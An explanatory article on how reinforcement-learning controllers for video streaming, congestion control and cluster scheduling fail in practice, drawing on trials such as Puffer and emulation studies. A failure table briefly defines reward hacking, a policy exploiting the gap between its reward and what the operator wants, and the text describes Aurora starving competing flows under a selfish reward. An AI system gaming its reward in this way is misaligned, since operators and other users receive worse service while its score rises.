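# How reinforcement learning controllers fail in networks and systems software, and what engineers have done about it

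## What does a learned controller do, and when has it failed?

A controller is a program that repeatedly observes a running system and adjusts it. Networks and data centres use many of them to pick the picture quality of a streamed video every few seconds, set how fast a computer sends data, assign jobs to machines, add copies of a web service when demand grows, and raise or lower a processor's clock speed. Most controllers in service follow a heuristic, a rule that engineers wrote by hand, without any learning. For example, Kubernetes, the most widely deployed software for running services across a cluster of machines, by default compares one measure of utilisation with a threshold and changes the number of copies of a service accordingly.

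Reinforcement learning is another way to arrive at the rule. A program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have trained controllers this way for all the tasks just listed. The appeal, according to *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026), is that a trained rule can fit its workload and act before demand arrives, whereas a hand-tuned one reacts to current conditions and needs retuning for each deployment. The paper also says that a decade of such work on managing services has produced large gains in simulators but no noticeable impact in production.

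### The loop in a video player

A streaming service cuts a video into chunks of a few seconds and stores each chunk at several bitrates. A higher bitrate gives a sharper picture but a bigger file. The player downloads the chunks in order into a buffer and plays them from it, and the picture freezes if the buffer empties. Adaptive bitrate (ABR) control means choosing the bitrate for each successive chunk. Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, used a neural network to make that choice. Their test video lasted 193 seconds and had 48 chunks, each available at six bitrates from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second.

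Whenever a chunk finishes downloading, the player sends the network an observation. It contains the throughput and download time of each of the last eight chunks, the seconds of video in the buffer, the size of the next chunk at every bitrate, the number of chunks left, and the bitrate of the last one. The policy, meaning the rule that maps an observation to an action, turns these figures into a probability for each bitrate. The action is the bitrate chosen. When that chunk has arrived in its turn, the player can work out the reward, the number that training tries to maximise:

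reward = q(R) − μT − |q(R) − q(R′)|

R is the chunk's bitrate, R′ is the previous chunk's bitrate, q(R) is the quality a viewer perceives at bitrate R, and T is the number of seconds the download froze the video. The last term penalises jumps in quality. In the simplest version, q(R) is the bitrate in megabits per second and μ is 4.3, so one second of freezing cancels out q(R) for a chunk at the top bitrate.

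Suppose the buffer holds 6 seconds of video, the last chunk had a bitrate of 1.85 megabits per second, and the network delivers a steady 2 megabits per second. A four-second chunk at the top bitrate of 4.3 megabits per second contains 17.2 megabits and takes 8.6 seconds to arrive. The video freezes for 2.6 seconds, and the reward is 4.3 − 11.18 − 2.45, or about −9.3. If the policy had stayed at 1.85, the chunk would have arrived in 3.7 seconds with no freeze, for a reward of 1.85. Choosing the top bitrate also makes the next decision harder, because it leaves 4 seconds in the buffer instead of 6.3.

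For that reason training aims at the return, which is the sum of rewards over the whole session. Write π for the policy and e for the trace, a recorded or generated sequence of outside conditions such as the bandwidth in each second. The objective is then the expected summed reward:

J(π; e) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The expectation averages over randomness in both the policy's choices and the system. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Mao and colleagues set it to 0.99 for Pensieve, so each choice is judged by its effect on rewards over roughly the next hundred steps.

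Pensieve was trained in a simple simulator. For each chunk of video, the simulator looks up the throughput in a trace, computes how long the chunk takes to download, drains the buffer by that time, adds the chunk's playing time and records any freeze. It covers 100 hours of video in 10 minutes. After each batch of decisions, the training algorithm compares the return that followed an action with the average return expected from that situation. It then changes the neural network's weights to make better-than-average actions more likely. A bonus for randomness, large at first and smaller later, keeps the policy trying alternatives. Once training ends, the player needs only the finished policy.

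A controller can also learn without a simulator. In offline reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses a fixed log of observations, actions and rewards produced by other controllers, and never tries an action of its own.

### The tasks and the systems

Pensieve is the standard example of a learned controller for ABR. The largest body of evidence on failure, though, concerns congestion control, which decides how fast a sender puts data into a network. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, while sending too fast fills the queue at the bottleneck link and causes delay and packet loss for everyone who shares it. Learned controllers are usually compared with two heuristics, Cubic and BBR. Cubic, the Linux default, speeds up until packets are lost and then slows down. BBR estimates the path's bandwidth and minimum delay and uses them to set its sending rate.

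Four learned congestion controllers recur in the literature. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, built Aurora, a small neural network that nudges the sending rate up or down based on a short history of delays and losses. Orca is a hybrid in which a learned policy resets the amount of data in flight at intervals while Cubic makes small corrections with every acknowledgement, as Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) describe in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*. Yen, Abbasloo and Chao (2023), in *Computers Can Learn from the Heuristic Designs and Master Internet Congestion Control*, trained Sage offline on logs of existing heuristics. Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, trained Astraea with several senders on the link at once and included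 fairness between them in the reward.

Two systems from overlapping teams schedule jobs. DeepRM (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*) packs jobs that each need several kinds of resource. Decima (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019, *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters*) schedules jobs made of dependent stages, deciding which stage runs next and how many workers each job gets. An autoscaler sets how many copies of a service run, or how large they are. The one by Rossi and colleagues stores its policy in a table and keeps learning while it runs. SmartOverclock adjusts processor frequency on cloud servers.

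### Why a data centre is unlike a game

Many of the best-known successes of reinforcement learning are in games, where a program can replay the same position many times and losing does no harm. In *Park*, Mao, Negi and colleagues assembled twelve systems tasks behind a common interface and explained why methods that work on games often fall short on systems tasks.

Much of a controller's reward depends on events it does not control. For example, a load balancer, a program that spreads incoming jobs over servers, might take the same action in the same state in two runs. If a burst of large jobs follows in one run and small jobs follow in the other, the penalty will be higher in the first. The action did not cause the difference, but the training algorithm receives only the reward, so it cannot tell. The Decima team had the same problem and reduced much of the effect of chance by taking into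 account the particular sequence of jobs that arrived when judging each decision.

A learned controller observes only part of the system's state, and it often observes the effects of its actions late. In congestion control, a sender receives acknowledgements but no direct report of the link's capacity, the queue's length or the number of competing senders. If it sends too fast, the resulting loss may appear only some time later. Jay and colleagues tested how much this delay matters by varying the discount factor, γ. With γ at 0, so that only the immediate reward counted, Aurora learned nothing useful. At 0.5 it eventually learned a reasonable policy, and at 0.99 it did so quickly. The delay is much longer in cluster management, where Khilji and colleagues put it at seconds to minutes for scaling a service and minutes to hours for moving one between machines.

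A production system also cannot be reset. An untrained scheduler makes poor decisions, so jobs pile up faster than it clears them, and if they keep arriving it never catches up. It learns almost nothing from training on that backlog. Decima's training therefore started with short runs and gradually lengthened them. Congestion control has a similar problem. Once the sending rate exceeds capacity and the queue is full, every rate above capacity earns about the same bad reward. To recover, the controller must send slowly for several steps in a row, which rarely happens through random exploration.

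When a controller trains on a live system, each bad trial freezes a customer's video or delays a customer's request. Live training is also slow, because the outcome of a video player's choice is known only when the chunk has arrived. Mao and colleagues estimate in the Park paper that a single learner would need more than ten years of real streaming to finish training that is practical in a simulator. So nearly everyone trains in simulation or from logs, and a controller often first runs under real conditions after its policy is fixed.

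Most systems tasks already have heuristics that work tolerably well and that engineers understand, so a learned controller should count as a failure if it is no more useful than those heuristics.

### Failure as avoidable loss

A low reward is weak evidence that anything is wrong with the controller. When a mobile connection drops out in a tunnel, no choice of bitrate will keep the video playing. Pensieve's designers excluded such cases from their data by keeping only traces whose throughput never fell below 0.2 megabits per second. A useful definition of failure should avoid counting such cases against the controller without requiring engineers to discard traces.

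Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, supply one. A controller fails when it forfeits performance that was there to be had. The measure is regret, the gap between what the best available policy achieves on a trace and what the controller achieves on the same trace:

regret(π; e) = J(best available policy; e) − J(π; e)

In an invented example, a learned controller and two heuristics, A and B, each send data for ten seconds over three links, and the reward is the number of megabits delivered.

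| Link (invented figures) | Heuristic A | Heuristic B | Learned controller | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage: no capacity at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow: 5 megabits per second | 48 | 46 | 45 | 3 |
| Fast but lossy: 100 megabits per second, with occasional random packet loss | 150 | 900 | 100 | 800 |

The learned controller earns its lowest raw reward during the outage and its highest on the lossy link, but ranking the cases by regret reverses that order. No controller could have moved data during the outage, and on the slow link the learned controller came within a few megabits of the best possible result. On the lossy link it wasted a connection that heuristic B used almost fully. An engineer who searched for the conditions with the lowest reward would find outages, as Hè and colleagues say earlier search tools often did.

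The same researchers tested Sage on an emulated link like the invented one, with high bandwidth and intermittent loss. Sage backed off sharply at each loss and delivered 94 percent less than BBR. On ordinary traces, it fell short of the best of three heuristics by an average of 1.7 percent, so engineers running only the usual benchmarks would have had little warning of this failure.

Nobody can compute the true optimum for a real network, so Hè and colleagues run several heuristics under identical conditions and treat the one that does best as the best available policy for a trace. This can only understate the regret, because a better policy may exist. Using several heuristics makes sense because none is best in all conditions. Yen and colleagues counted how often each existing scheme came within 10 percent of the best result. Cubic did so in 67 percent of the tests where a sender shared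 the link with Cubic traffic, but in only about 17 percent of those where the sender had the link to itself. For Vegas, an older scheme that reacts to delay, the figures were under 1 percent and about 39 percent.

This also means that the comparator, the controller against which a learned one is measured, changes with the trace. Mazilu and colleagues changed the bandwidth and the random loss rate every ten seconds, with losses of up to 5 percent. The rate of BBR version 3 collapsed, while Sage withstood the loss. The two findings are compatible because loss alone does not make Sage fail, and BBR is a good comparator on some lossy links and a useless one on others. Some regret is also normal, since the best policy is chosen in hindsight for each trace and no single controller could match it on all of them. Only a large regret under conditions that the operator can expect to meet should count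 as failure.

The weak point of the definition is J. Liao and colleagues ran several Aurora senders on one 80-megabit link and found Aurora so aggressive that other flows got no share of the bandwidth. Aurora's reward counts the sender's own throughput, delay and loss. If J is that reward, a sender that takes the whole link performs very well and has almost no regret. Exposing the failure requires computing J from what the operator wants, which here is decent service for every flow, regardless of the reward used in training.

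### Kinds of failure

Operators rarely see regret directly, because nobody is running the best alternative on the same traffic. They see symptoms, which can have more than one cause. When Mazilu and colleagues suddenly lengthened the delay of an emulated path, Orca's sending rate collapsed. They trace this to Orca's reliance on the smallest delay it has measured so far, a figure the change had made obsolete. This failure could correctly be classed under either bad measurements or unfamiliar conditions, so the table groups failures by their main cause. In the table, telemetry means the measurements a running system reports about itself, and a service-level objective is a performance target the operator has committed to meet.

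| Kind of failure | Cause | Sign an operator would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation gap | The training simulator leaves out behaviour of the real system | The controller beats the heuristic in tests and loses to it on live traffic |
| Distribution shift | Conditions in use differ from those in training | After a change in bandwidth, delay or workload, the controller's output collapses, oscillates or does not move |
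| Reward misspecification | The reward differs from what the operator wants; reward hacking is the case where the policy exploits the difference | The reward rises while complaints or missed service-level objectives rise too |
| Unfair sharing | Training involved a single controller, or the reward counts only its own traffic | One flow holds most of a link and its neighbours get almost nothing |
| Harm from live learning | Trial actions reach real users | Service dips for short periods with no change in load |
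| Bad telemetry | Measurements arrive late, noisy or out of date | Corrections come after the need has passed, and capacity overshoots in both directions |
| Late decisions | The policy needs more computing time than the control interval allows | Processor use climbs and actions miss their interval |

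## Why do controllers that win in simulation lose on real networks?

The best evidence on the simulation gap comes from Puffer, a free website that streams live American television to viewers in the United States. Yan, Ayers and colleagues (*Learning in situ*, 2020) built it at Stanford University to run a randomised trial of adaptive bitrate (ABR) schemes. Each time a visitor opened the player, the site picked a scheme at random and did not reveal which one. The schemes therefore faced the same mix of connections and viewers, and viewers' opinions of a scheme could not influence how long they watched.

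Puffer encoded every two-second chunk of video in ten versions, from about 200 to 5,500 kilobits per second. The main trial ran for about eight months of 2019 and covered 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of viewing. The team recorded the stall ratio, which is the share of viewing time lost to freezes, and the picture quality. They measured quality in decibels using SSIM, which compares a compressed picture with the original.

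| Scheme | How it chooses a chunk | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBA | Caps the chunk's size according to how full the buffer is, then takes the best picture under the cap | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| MPC-HM | Predicts throughput from the last five downloads and plans several chunks ahead | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | A more cautious variant of MPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |
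| Pensieve | Neural network trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| Fugu | Plans ahead like MPC-HM, using a learned predictor | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |

Pensieve had beaten BBA and both MPC schemes in its designers' tests. On Puffer it stalled slightly less than BBA, but the difference was within the margin of error, and its picture quality was worse. Each scheme's stall ratio was the same in a 2019 preprint of *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues), which covered 458,801 streams and lacked the last months of data. BBA also had the better picture in the preprint, at 16.8 dB compared with 16.5 dB for Pensieve. Pensieve's reward counts bitrate instead of picture quality, which may explain part of its lower quality, but BBA also delivered a higher average bitrate.

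### Fugu: a learned predictor inside a conventional planner

Fugu, the team's own design, was the only scheme to beat BBA consistently on both measures. It uses a neural network only to predict how long a chunk of a given size will take to arrive, and a conventional planning algorithm then chooses the bitrate. In Pensieve, the neural network makes that choice. Fugu's planner scores each chunk by the same three terms as Pensieve's reward, but it measures quality as SSIM in decibels and subtracts 100 points for each second of stalling.

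The planner can calculate all of this in advance except the stalling, which depends on when the chunk arrives, so the neural network predicts the transmission time. It takes as input the sizes and transmission times of the last eight chunks, the size of the proposed chunk, and connection statistics from the server's networking software, such as the round-trip time and the amount of data in flight. It outputs a probability for each of 21 ranges of transmission time, most of them half a second wide. The planner finds the choices for the next five chunks with the highest expected total score, sends the first chunk, and plans again for the following one.

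The probabilities matter because a stall is usually unlikely but heavily penalized. Suppose the buffer holds 2 seconds, and a large chunk has a 90 percent chance of arriving in 1 second and a 10 percent chance of taking 6. A planner that uses only the most likely time predicts no stall. Fugu's planner calculates an expected stall of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 seconds and subtracts 40 points, far more than a better picture could add. When Yan and colleagues deployed a version that predicted a single time, its stall ratio was five times worse. That comparison covered only 39 days of viewing, but the effect was very large.

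Fugu trains its network by supervised learning, adjusting it until its predictions match recorded outcomes. Every chunk that Puffer sends, under any scheme, provides a training example with a known outcome. Fugu can therefore train on data from the deployment, without the simulator that reinforcement learning usually needs.

### What the training data left out

In early 2019 the team also assigned some viewers to a second copy of Fugu, whose predictor was trained on data from an emulator, a program that makes a local connection behave like a recorded network. This copy performed far worse than every other scheme in the trial. It differed from the ordinary Fugu only in its training data, so the result is the clearest demonstration of the simulation gap on Puffer.

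The same emulator also misranked finished controllers. Yan and colleagues followed the method of the Pensieve tests, with a fixed delay of 40 milliseconds and capacity taken from broadband traces collected by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In that setting, Pensieve stalled least of all the schemes, and BBA had no particular advantage.

Yan and colleagues think the traces missed the heavy tails of real traffic, which are extreme values that are rare but still common enough to dominate the totals. Only 4 percent of Puffer's streams stalled. Slow paths, those averaging under 6 megabits per second, accounted for 14 percent of viewing time but 83 percent of stalling. A controller can do well on nearly all of its training data and still learn little about the connections where most stalling occurs. Throughputs in the FCC traces were also distributed very differently from those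 in Puffer's sessions.

Pensieve's problems went beyond unrepresentative traces. The team retrained it on throughput recorded in real Puffer sessions and tested it on the site for a month in early 2020, in a comparison covering 244,028 streams. The retrained version did better than the original but still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu. Yan and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. A throughput trace does not capture changing delays, competing traffic, or the way throughput depends on chunk size. Pensieve's designers had tested it mostly on a single video, while Puffer streams a constantly changing supply. Chance also affects the reward much more than a small change in action does, which hampers reinforcement learning in particular.

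Fresh data mattered less than the team expected. They retrained Fugu every day on the previous two weeks of viewing, then compared it with versions of the predictor up to 11 months old. Over 10.7 years of viewing, they found no benefit from daily retraining. The choice of data may matter more than its age. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (2024) describes Memento, a method that selects which Puffer data to keep for retraining Fugu's predictor, to improve its worst predictions. The retrained version spent 14 percent less time stalled over ten years of viewing, with almost no loss of picture quality. Memento triggered only seven retrainings in about nine months, four of them in the first eight days.

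### How much viewing a fair comparison needs

Ten years of viewing data is barely enough to detect a 14 percent improvement. In the main trial, each scheme had at least 2.5 years of data, but the 95 percent confidence interval on its stall ratio extended 13 to 21 percent either side of the average. Yan and colleagues calculate that with one year of data per scheme, a 20 percent difference in stalling would be statistically indistinguishable from chance.

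The margins are this wide because stalls are rare. In 13.1 years of viewing across five schemes, the video was frozen for a total of 7.9 days, or about a day and a half per scheme. A few viewers with terrible connections can therefore shift a scheme's stall ratio noticeably. Margins usually shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so halving them takes four times as much viewing.

Earlier papers reported gains of 10 to 25 percent for new ABR schemes, based on simulations or on field tests lasting hours or days. A field test that short on a site of Puffer's size could not have detected such gains, so a positive result from one is weak evidence of improvement. A null result is equally weak evidence that two schemes perform the same, including for the stall ratios of Pensieve and BBA in the table.

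Puffer had about 60 viewers at a time, whereas Yan and colleagues understood that YouTube had more than 60 million, enough to accumulate 13.1 years of viewing in about seven seconds. But on large services, the controller may barely affect the outcome that operators care about. *Towards User-level QoE* (2025) reports a five-day test of a production ABR algorithm against two variants. One variant delivered the highest video quality and the other the least stalling, yet total watch time did not differ significantly among the three. Viewers may have been indifferent to differences of that size, or five days may have been too short to reveal a small effect. Only about 10 percent of the users had an average bandwidth below what the highest bitrate requires, so any sensible controller would have been adequate for most users.

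Simulators avoid this noise because an engineer can run every controller on the same trace, but they introduce an error that more data does not reduce.

### Why a recorded trace misleads

A typical ABR simulator tests a new controller by replaying the throughput recorded in real sessions. That throughput depended partly on what the old controller chose to download, so the new controller could have received a different one. A connection starts slowly and speeds up as acknowledgements return, and it may slow down again after a pause, so a small chunk can finish before the connection reaches full speed. In *Veritas*, Bothra, Gao and colleagues (2022) sent files of different sizes over an emulated link with a constant capacity of 18 megabits per second. Small files achieved much less than that, and only large ones came close. A log from a cautious controller that favours small chunks therefore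 makes the network look slower than it is.

Puffer assigns viewers to algorithms at random, which makes this bias visible in real data. The viewers assigned to BBA and to BOLA2, another heuristic, therefore had the same mix of network paths. Yet in *CausalSim*, Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) found that the two groups' recorded throughputs had clearly different distributions. When they simulated BBA on the BOLA2 group's traces, the predicted buffer levels looked more like BOLA2's than BBA's. A neural network trained on the logs to predict buffer levels was wrong in the same way.

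Their correction, CausalSim, separates the hidden state of the network from the effect of the controller's choice. In the simplest case, the recorded throughput is the product of two numbers:

throughput = a(action) × u(network)

As an invented example, suppose one scheme always picks the low bitrate and its viewers average 2 megabits per second, while another always picks the high bitrate and its viewers average 3. Random assignment means that u has the same average in both groups, so the difference must come from a, which is 1.5 times as large for the high bitrate. A session that recorded 4 megabits per second at the low bitrate would therefore have achieved about 6 at the high one, whereas ordinary replay would have used 4.

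Real schemes mix their actions, and network conditions need more than one number to describe, so the working version of CausalSim uses three neural networks. The first estimates the hidden conditions from the action and the resulting throughput. The second is trained to predict, from that estimate alone, which scheme was running. Because the schemes were assigned at random, the true conditions don't depend on the scheme, so training pushes the first network towards estimates that the second can't use to identify it. The third predicts what a different action would have led to under the same conditions.

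Alomar and colleagues tested CausalSim on more than ten months of Puffer data by hiding one scheme's results and predicting them from the others. CausalSim's predicted stall ratios were wrong by 2 to 28 percent, compared with 49 to 68 percent for the ordinary simulator and 29 to 187 percent for the neural network trained directly on the logs. But CausalSim ranked two schemes with very similar performance in the wrong order, so it is better at finding large improvements than at telling similar schemes apart.

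Researchers used the CausalSim simulator to retune BOLA1, a heuristic related to BOLA2 that had stalled 82 percent more than BBA on the live site Puffer. They evaluated over 150 settings of BOLA1 and BBA in two days of simulation. CausalSim predicted that a retuned BOLA1 would stall less than BBA, while an ordinary simulator predicted that it would stall 34 percent more. On Puffer, the retuned version stalled about 30 percent less than BBA, with similar picture quality. This matched the direction CausalSim predicted, although only one variant was deployed.

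CausalSim needs logs from a randomised trial, which many operators do not have. Veritas, a method by Bothra and colleagues, does not need them. It infers a range of bandwidths that the path could have had, using the state of the connection at the start of each download, which a server can log, and a model of how that state limits throughput. The researchers tested it in an emulator, where they set the bandwidth and so knew the true outcome. When they asked what would happen if a service offered higher video qualities, ordinary replay predicted a median stall ratio of about 6.7 percent, while Veritas correctly predicted a ratio close to zero. Veritas has less evidence from real traffic than CausalSim does, and it relies on engineers to specify correctly how the connection behaves.

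Fugu's predictor is open to the same bias. Bothra and colleagues trained it on logs from an MPC controller, half from very poor links and half from very good ones. The controller had requested large chunks mainly on the good links, so the predictor learned that large chunks arrive quickly and badly underestimated how long they would take on a poor link. The experiment was deliberately extreme, whereas Puffer's logs come from several schemes and all kinds of connection, which should weaken the effect but may not remove it.

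### Reinforcement learning wins on Puffer, then loses elsewhere

The 2020 results suggested that policies trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator were at a disadvantage on real networks. *Plume* (Patel, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presented the strongest counterexample, a controller called Gelato. It descends from Pensieve and was trained in a simulator on 40,000 Puffer traces. Its reward uses SSIM, and it observes the size and quality of every version of the next five chunks, along with a longer history of stalls.

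Plume selects the traces Gelato trains on. In Puffer's data from April and May 2021, fewer than 6.5 percent of traces had an average throughput below the bitrate of the highest-quality video. A policy that trains on randomly drawn traces therefore trains almost entirely on connections where the choice is easy. Plume computes statistical features of each trace, groups similar traces into clusters, and weights each trace by one divided by its cluster's share of the data. Traces in a cluster with 5 percent of the data get a weight of 20, for example, and every cluster is equally likely to appear in training. A more elaborate version keeps shifting the weights towards clusters where the policy seems to have the most room to improve, but it performed about the same on these data.

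Gelato ran on Puffer from October 2022 to October 2023, in a comparison totaling 58.9 years of viewing. With Plume, it stalled 75 percent less than the BOLA1 variant tuned by CausalSim, 78 percent less than a version of Fugu trained in February 2019, and 81 percent less than BBA. Its picture quality was also 0.12 to 0.28 dB higher than that of all three. These differences are far larger than Puffer's margins of error.

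Balanced training accounts for only part of the improvement. A copy of Gelato trained on randomly drawn traces already stalled 45 percent less than the tuned BOLA1, and Plume cut the remaining stalls by a little more than half. The rest of the gain came from some combination of Gelato's inputs, reward and network design. Gelato trained in an ordinary simulator that replays recorded throughput, so the bias that Alomar and colleagues measured does not always prevent a controller from learning a good policy.

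Patel and colleagues also dispute that a predictor with a planner is the safer design. In *Practically High Performant Neural Adaptive Video Streaming* (2024), the published version of the work, they point out that a planner needs accurate predictions for every bitrate, including those rarely found in the logs, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning needs only to find choices that work. They add that the planner's errors compound as it plans further ahead.

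*Into the Wild* (Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues, 2025) tested the same controllers outside Puffer, using servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai and 11,156 paid viewers in 93 countries. In March 2025, both versions of Gelato were still beating Fugu on Puffer. On the new servers, however, their stall ratios were nearly four times Fugu's, and above 3 percent in São Paulo. BBA, which came last on Puffer, stalled about as little as Fugu but had worse picture quality.

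Hoffman and colleagues argue that Puffer's audience has become unrepresentative because people whose video keeps freezing stop coming back. Their evidence is that the stall ratio of the February 2019 version of Fugu fell by about half on Puffer over six years, without any retraining. Faster home connections could also explain some of that drop. Paying people to watch removes this kind of selection, since they stay whether or not the video freezes.

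Their trial was small by Puffer's standards, with 510 hours of viewing, only 20 of them from Mumbai. The average session lasted 2 minutes and 45 seconds, and they averaged over sessions, so a single five-second freeze gives a typical session a stall ratio of 3 percent. The results apply more to the first minutes of a stream than to long viewing sessions. Even so, a fourfold difference is hard to attribute to chance, and it reverses the ranking from a year of testing on Puffer.

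Both Fugu and Gelato learned from Puffer's data, so training on a single site cannot by itself explain why only Gelato did so badly elsewhere. Hoffman and colleagues attribute the difference to Fugu's hybrid design. Another possible explanation is that Fugu's training data came from the weeks after Puffer's launch, when its audience was more varied, while Gelato's traces date from 2021. Training both designs on the same traces and running them on the same servers would distinguish between these explanations.

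## What happens when conditions leave the training range?

Even a simulator that reproduces networks accurately may cover too few kinds of them. A deployed controller will eventually encounter a bandwidth, delay or buffer size that was missing from its training. This is called distribution shift, and it has been tested most systematically in congestion control.

In 2025, Mazilu and colleagues at the University of Sussex ran the largest of these tests, with 6,270 flows over 404 hours on an emulated network. They compared three controllers trained by reinforcement learning (Orca, Sage and Astraea) with the heuristics Cubic and BBR version 3, and with PCC Vivace, which has no training phase. Vivace tries slightly higher and lower sending rates on the live connection and moves towards whichever scores better. The team used the trained policies published by the controllers' designers, so faulty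 retraining cannot explain the results.

In the main test of responsiveness, a single flow ran alone on the link for 300 seconds. Every ten seconds, the team drew a new bandwidth between 1 and 100 megabits per second and a new base delay (the round-trip time when no packets are queued) between 20 and 200 milliseconds. They repeated the test 50 times and gave every controller the same sequences of conditions. Cubic followed the available bandwidth best, with BBR a little behind. Astraea achieved less than half of the possible throughput, Orca also did badly, and Sage delivered the least data.

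These policies had trained on many of the individual conditions. Astraea's training, for instance, covered links of 40 to 100 megabits per second with base delays of 10 to 140 milliseconds. But none of the three had trained on connections whose base delay changed partway through. Sage's training included changes in bandwidth, but only by a few fixed multiples. A training range therefore has to cover how conditions change as well as the values they take.

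Vivace did much worse than Cubic and BBR too, although its designers had found it the best controller in a similar test with delays of only up to 100 milliseconds. Constants chosen by engineers, like trained weights, can have a limited working range. Mazilu and colleagues point out that Vivace adjusts its rate once per round trip and caps how fast the rate can grow, so it responds slowly when delays are long.

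### How a longer route comes to look like congestion

A connection's base delay rises when the network moves it to a longer route, which happens frequently on links through low-orbit satellites. The sender can measure only the total round-trip time, which is the base delay plus any time spent in queues. Many controllers assume the base delay is the lowest round-trip time seen so far and attribute the rest to queueing.

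Orca's reward depends on this estimate. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, give it in a form equivalent to the following:

reward = (T − λL) / B × D, where D = min(1, m × RTTmin / RTT)

T is the throughput, L the loss rate, λ the weight on losses, and B the maximum bandwidth. RTT is the current round-trip time, RTTmin is the lowest observed, and m is a margin that keeps short queues from being penalized.

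Suppose m is 1.25 and a connection uses an uncongested path with a base delay of 40 milliseconds. RTT and RTTmin are both 40, so D is 1. The connection then moves to another uncongested path with a base delay of 160 milliseconds. RTT rises to 160 and RTTmin stays at 40, so D drops to 0.31. A queue of 120 milliseconds on the original path would have produced the same values.

During training the base delay never changed within a connection, so a high RTT relative to RTTmin always meant a queue, and sending more slowly always drained it. The finished policy no longer uses the reward, but it still receives RTTmin as an input and slows down as it did in training. Because there is no queue to drain this time, RTT stays at 160, the next observation again indicates congestion, and the policy slows down further. The sending rate can collapse on an empty link and stay low for as long as the old minimum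 remains in memory.

A move to a shorter route causes no immediate trouble, because the new minimum delay replaces the old one at once, but it makes every later increase look worse. In the Sussex test, the base delay averaged 110 milliseconds. After ten random draws, a sender that remembered the lowest base delay for the whole connection would have had a minimum of about 36 milliseconds on average, so an empty link would usually have looked congested.

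The recordings of individual flows fit this explanation. At 140 seconds in one run, Orca collapsed after a jump in the base delay, and it did not respond when the bandwidth increased ten seconds later. Astraea failed the same way at 120 seconds. Cubic does not have this problem because it reacts only to packet loss. BBR relies on a minimum delay, but it periodically reduces the data in flight to measure that delay again.

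An outdated minimum delay is probably not the only cause. In Mazilu and colleagues' test with random loss, the bandwidth kept changing but the base delay stayed at 100 milliseconds. The three trained controllers, Sage, Orca and Astraea, withstood the loss, while BBR did not. But the three used the link only slightly better than in the first test, and Vivace still beat them all. This suggests that large swings in bandwidth were a problem for them even when the minimum delay was correct.

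Chen and colleagues obtained a more favourable result for learned controllers. They trained a program to make a given controller waste as much capacity as possible by varying a link's bandwidth between 1 and 96 megabits per second, with a limit on how sharply it could change. Compared with random variation, the worst trace they found reduced link use by 12 percentage points for Orca and 7 for Canopy, a related learned design. Cubic lost 19 points, and three other heuristics lost between 17 and 30. The link delay was fixed at 10 milliseconds, so the minimum delay stayed valid and feedback arrived quickly. Learned controllers may therefore cope well with changing bandwidth on a short, stable path and still fail when the path itself changes. Chen and colleagues left varying the delay to future work.

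### Above and below the trained bandwidths

An earlier experiment isolates the effect of unfamiliar bandwidth. *RayNet* (Giacomoni, Benny and Parisis, 2023) trained a simple congestion controller in a packet-level simulator, on links with bandwidths of 64 to 128 megabits per second, round-trip times of 16 to 64 milliseconds and buffers of 80 to 800 packets. It then varied each property in turn, going beyond its trained range, while holding the other two at the middle of theirs.

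Within the trained bandwidths, the controller achieved its highest throughput with short queues and almost no loss. On slower links it kept too much data in flight, which overfilled the buffer and caused delay and loss. On faster links it sent too little to use the available capacity.

A policy that learned to keep about the same number of packets in flight on every link could make both errors, as a rough calculation shows. The data needed to fill a path is its bandwidth multiplied by its base delay. At 96 megabits per second and 40 milliseconds, the middle of the trained ranges, that is about 320 packets of 1,500 bytes. If the policy sends 320 packets on a link of 16 megabits per second with the same base delay, only 53 fit on the path, and the other 267 wait in the queue and add 200 milliseconds of delay. On a link of 384 megabits per second, 320 packets use only a quarter of the capacity.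 The policy could have learned a fixed number like this because the number of packets in flight was one of its four inputs.

Unfamiliar delays did less harm than unfamiliar bandwidths in this experiment. Each simulated path kept the same base delay throughout, so the controller's minimum did not go out of date as it did in the Sussex test.

The Sussex team found that published controllers also differ in how they fail outside their training ranges. Orca struggled to use bandwidths even slightly beyond those in its training. Sage worked over a wider range of conditions, but its sending rate oscillated and was slow to settle. It lost many packets when buffers were shallower than any it had trained on, and its results there varied considerably from run to run. It behaved much like Cubic, one of the heuristics in its training logs, at a base delay of 200 milliseconds, which was also outside its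 range. Astraea continued to use links efficiently far outside its range but stopped sharing them fairly, a failure that total throughput alone would not reveal.

One possible remedy is to remove absolute quantities from the policy's inputs. Mazilu and colleagues describe Jury, a controller whose policy receives only changes in loss and in normalised delay. The policy outputs a range of acceptable rate changes, and a fixed rule picks one based on how much of the link the flow appears to occupy. Jury's designers report that it works far beyond its training conditions, but Mazilu's team could not check this because the code was unavailable.

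### Why a wider range can make training worse

The obvious remedy, training on every condition the controller might meet, can reduce its advantage over heuristics. *GENET* (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) tested this remedy on video streaming, congestion control and load balancing. For each task, it trained policies on small, medium and large ranges of conditions and tested them on new conditions drawn from the same range, so there was no distribution shift. The policies' advantage over heuristics shrank rapidly as the range widened. Even where they were still ahead on average, they lost to the heuristic in a substantial fraction of the tests.

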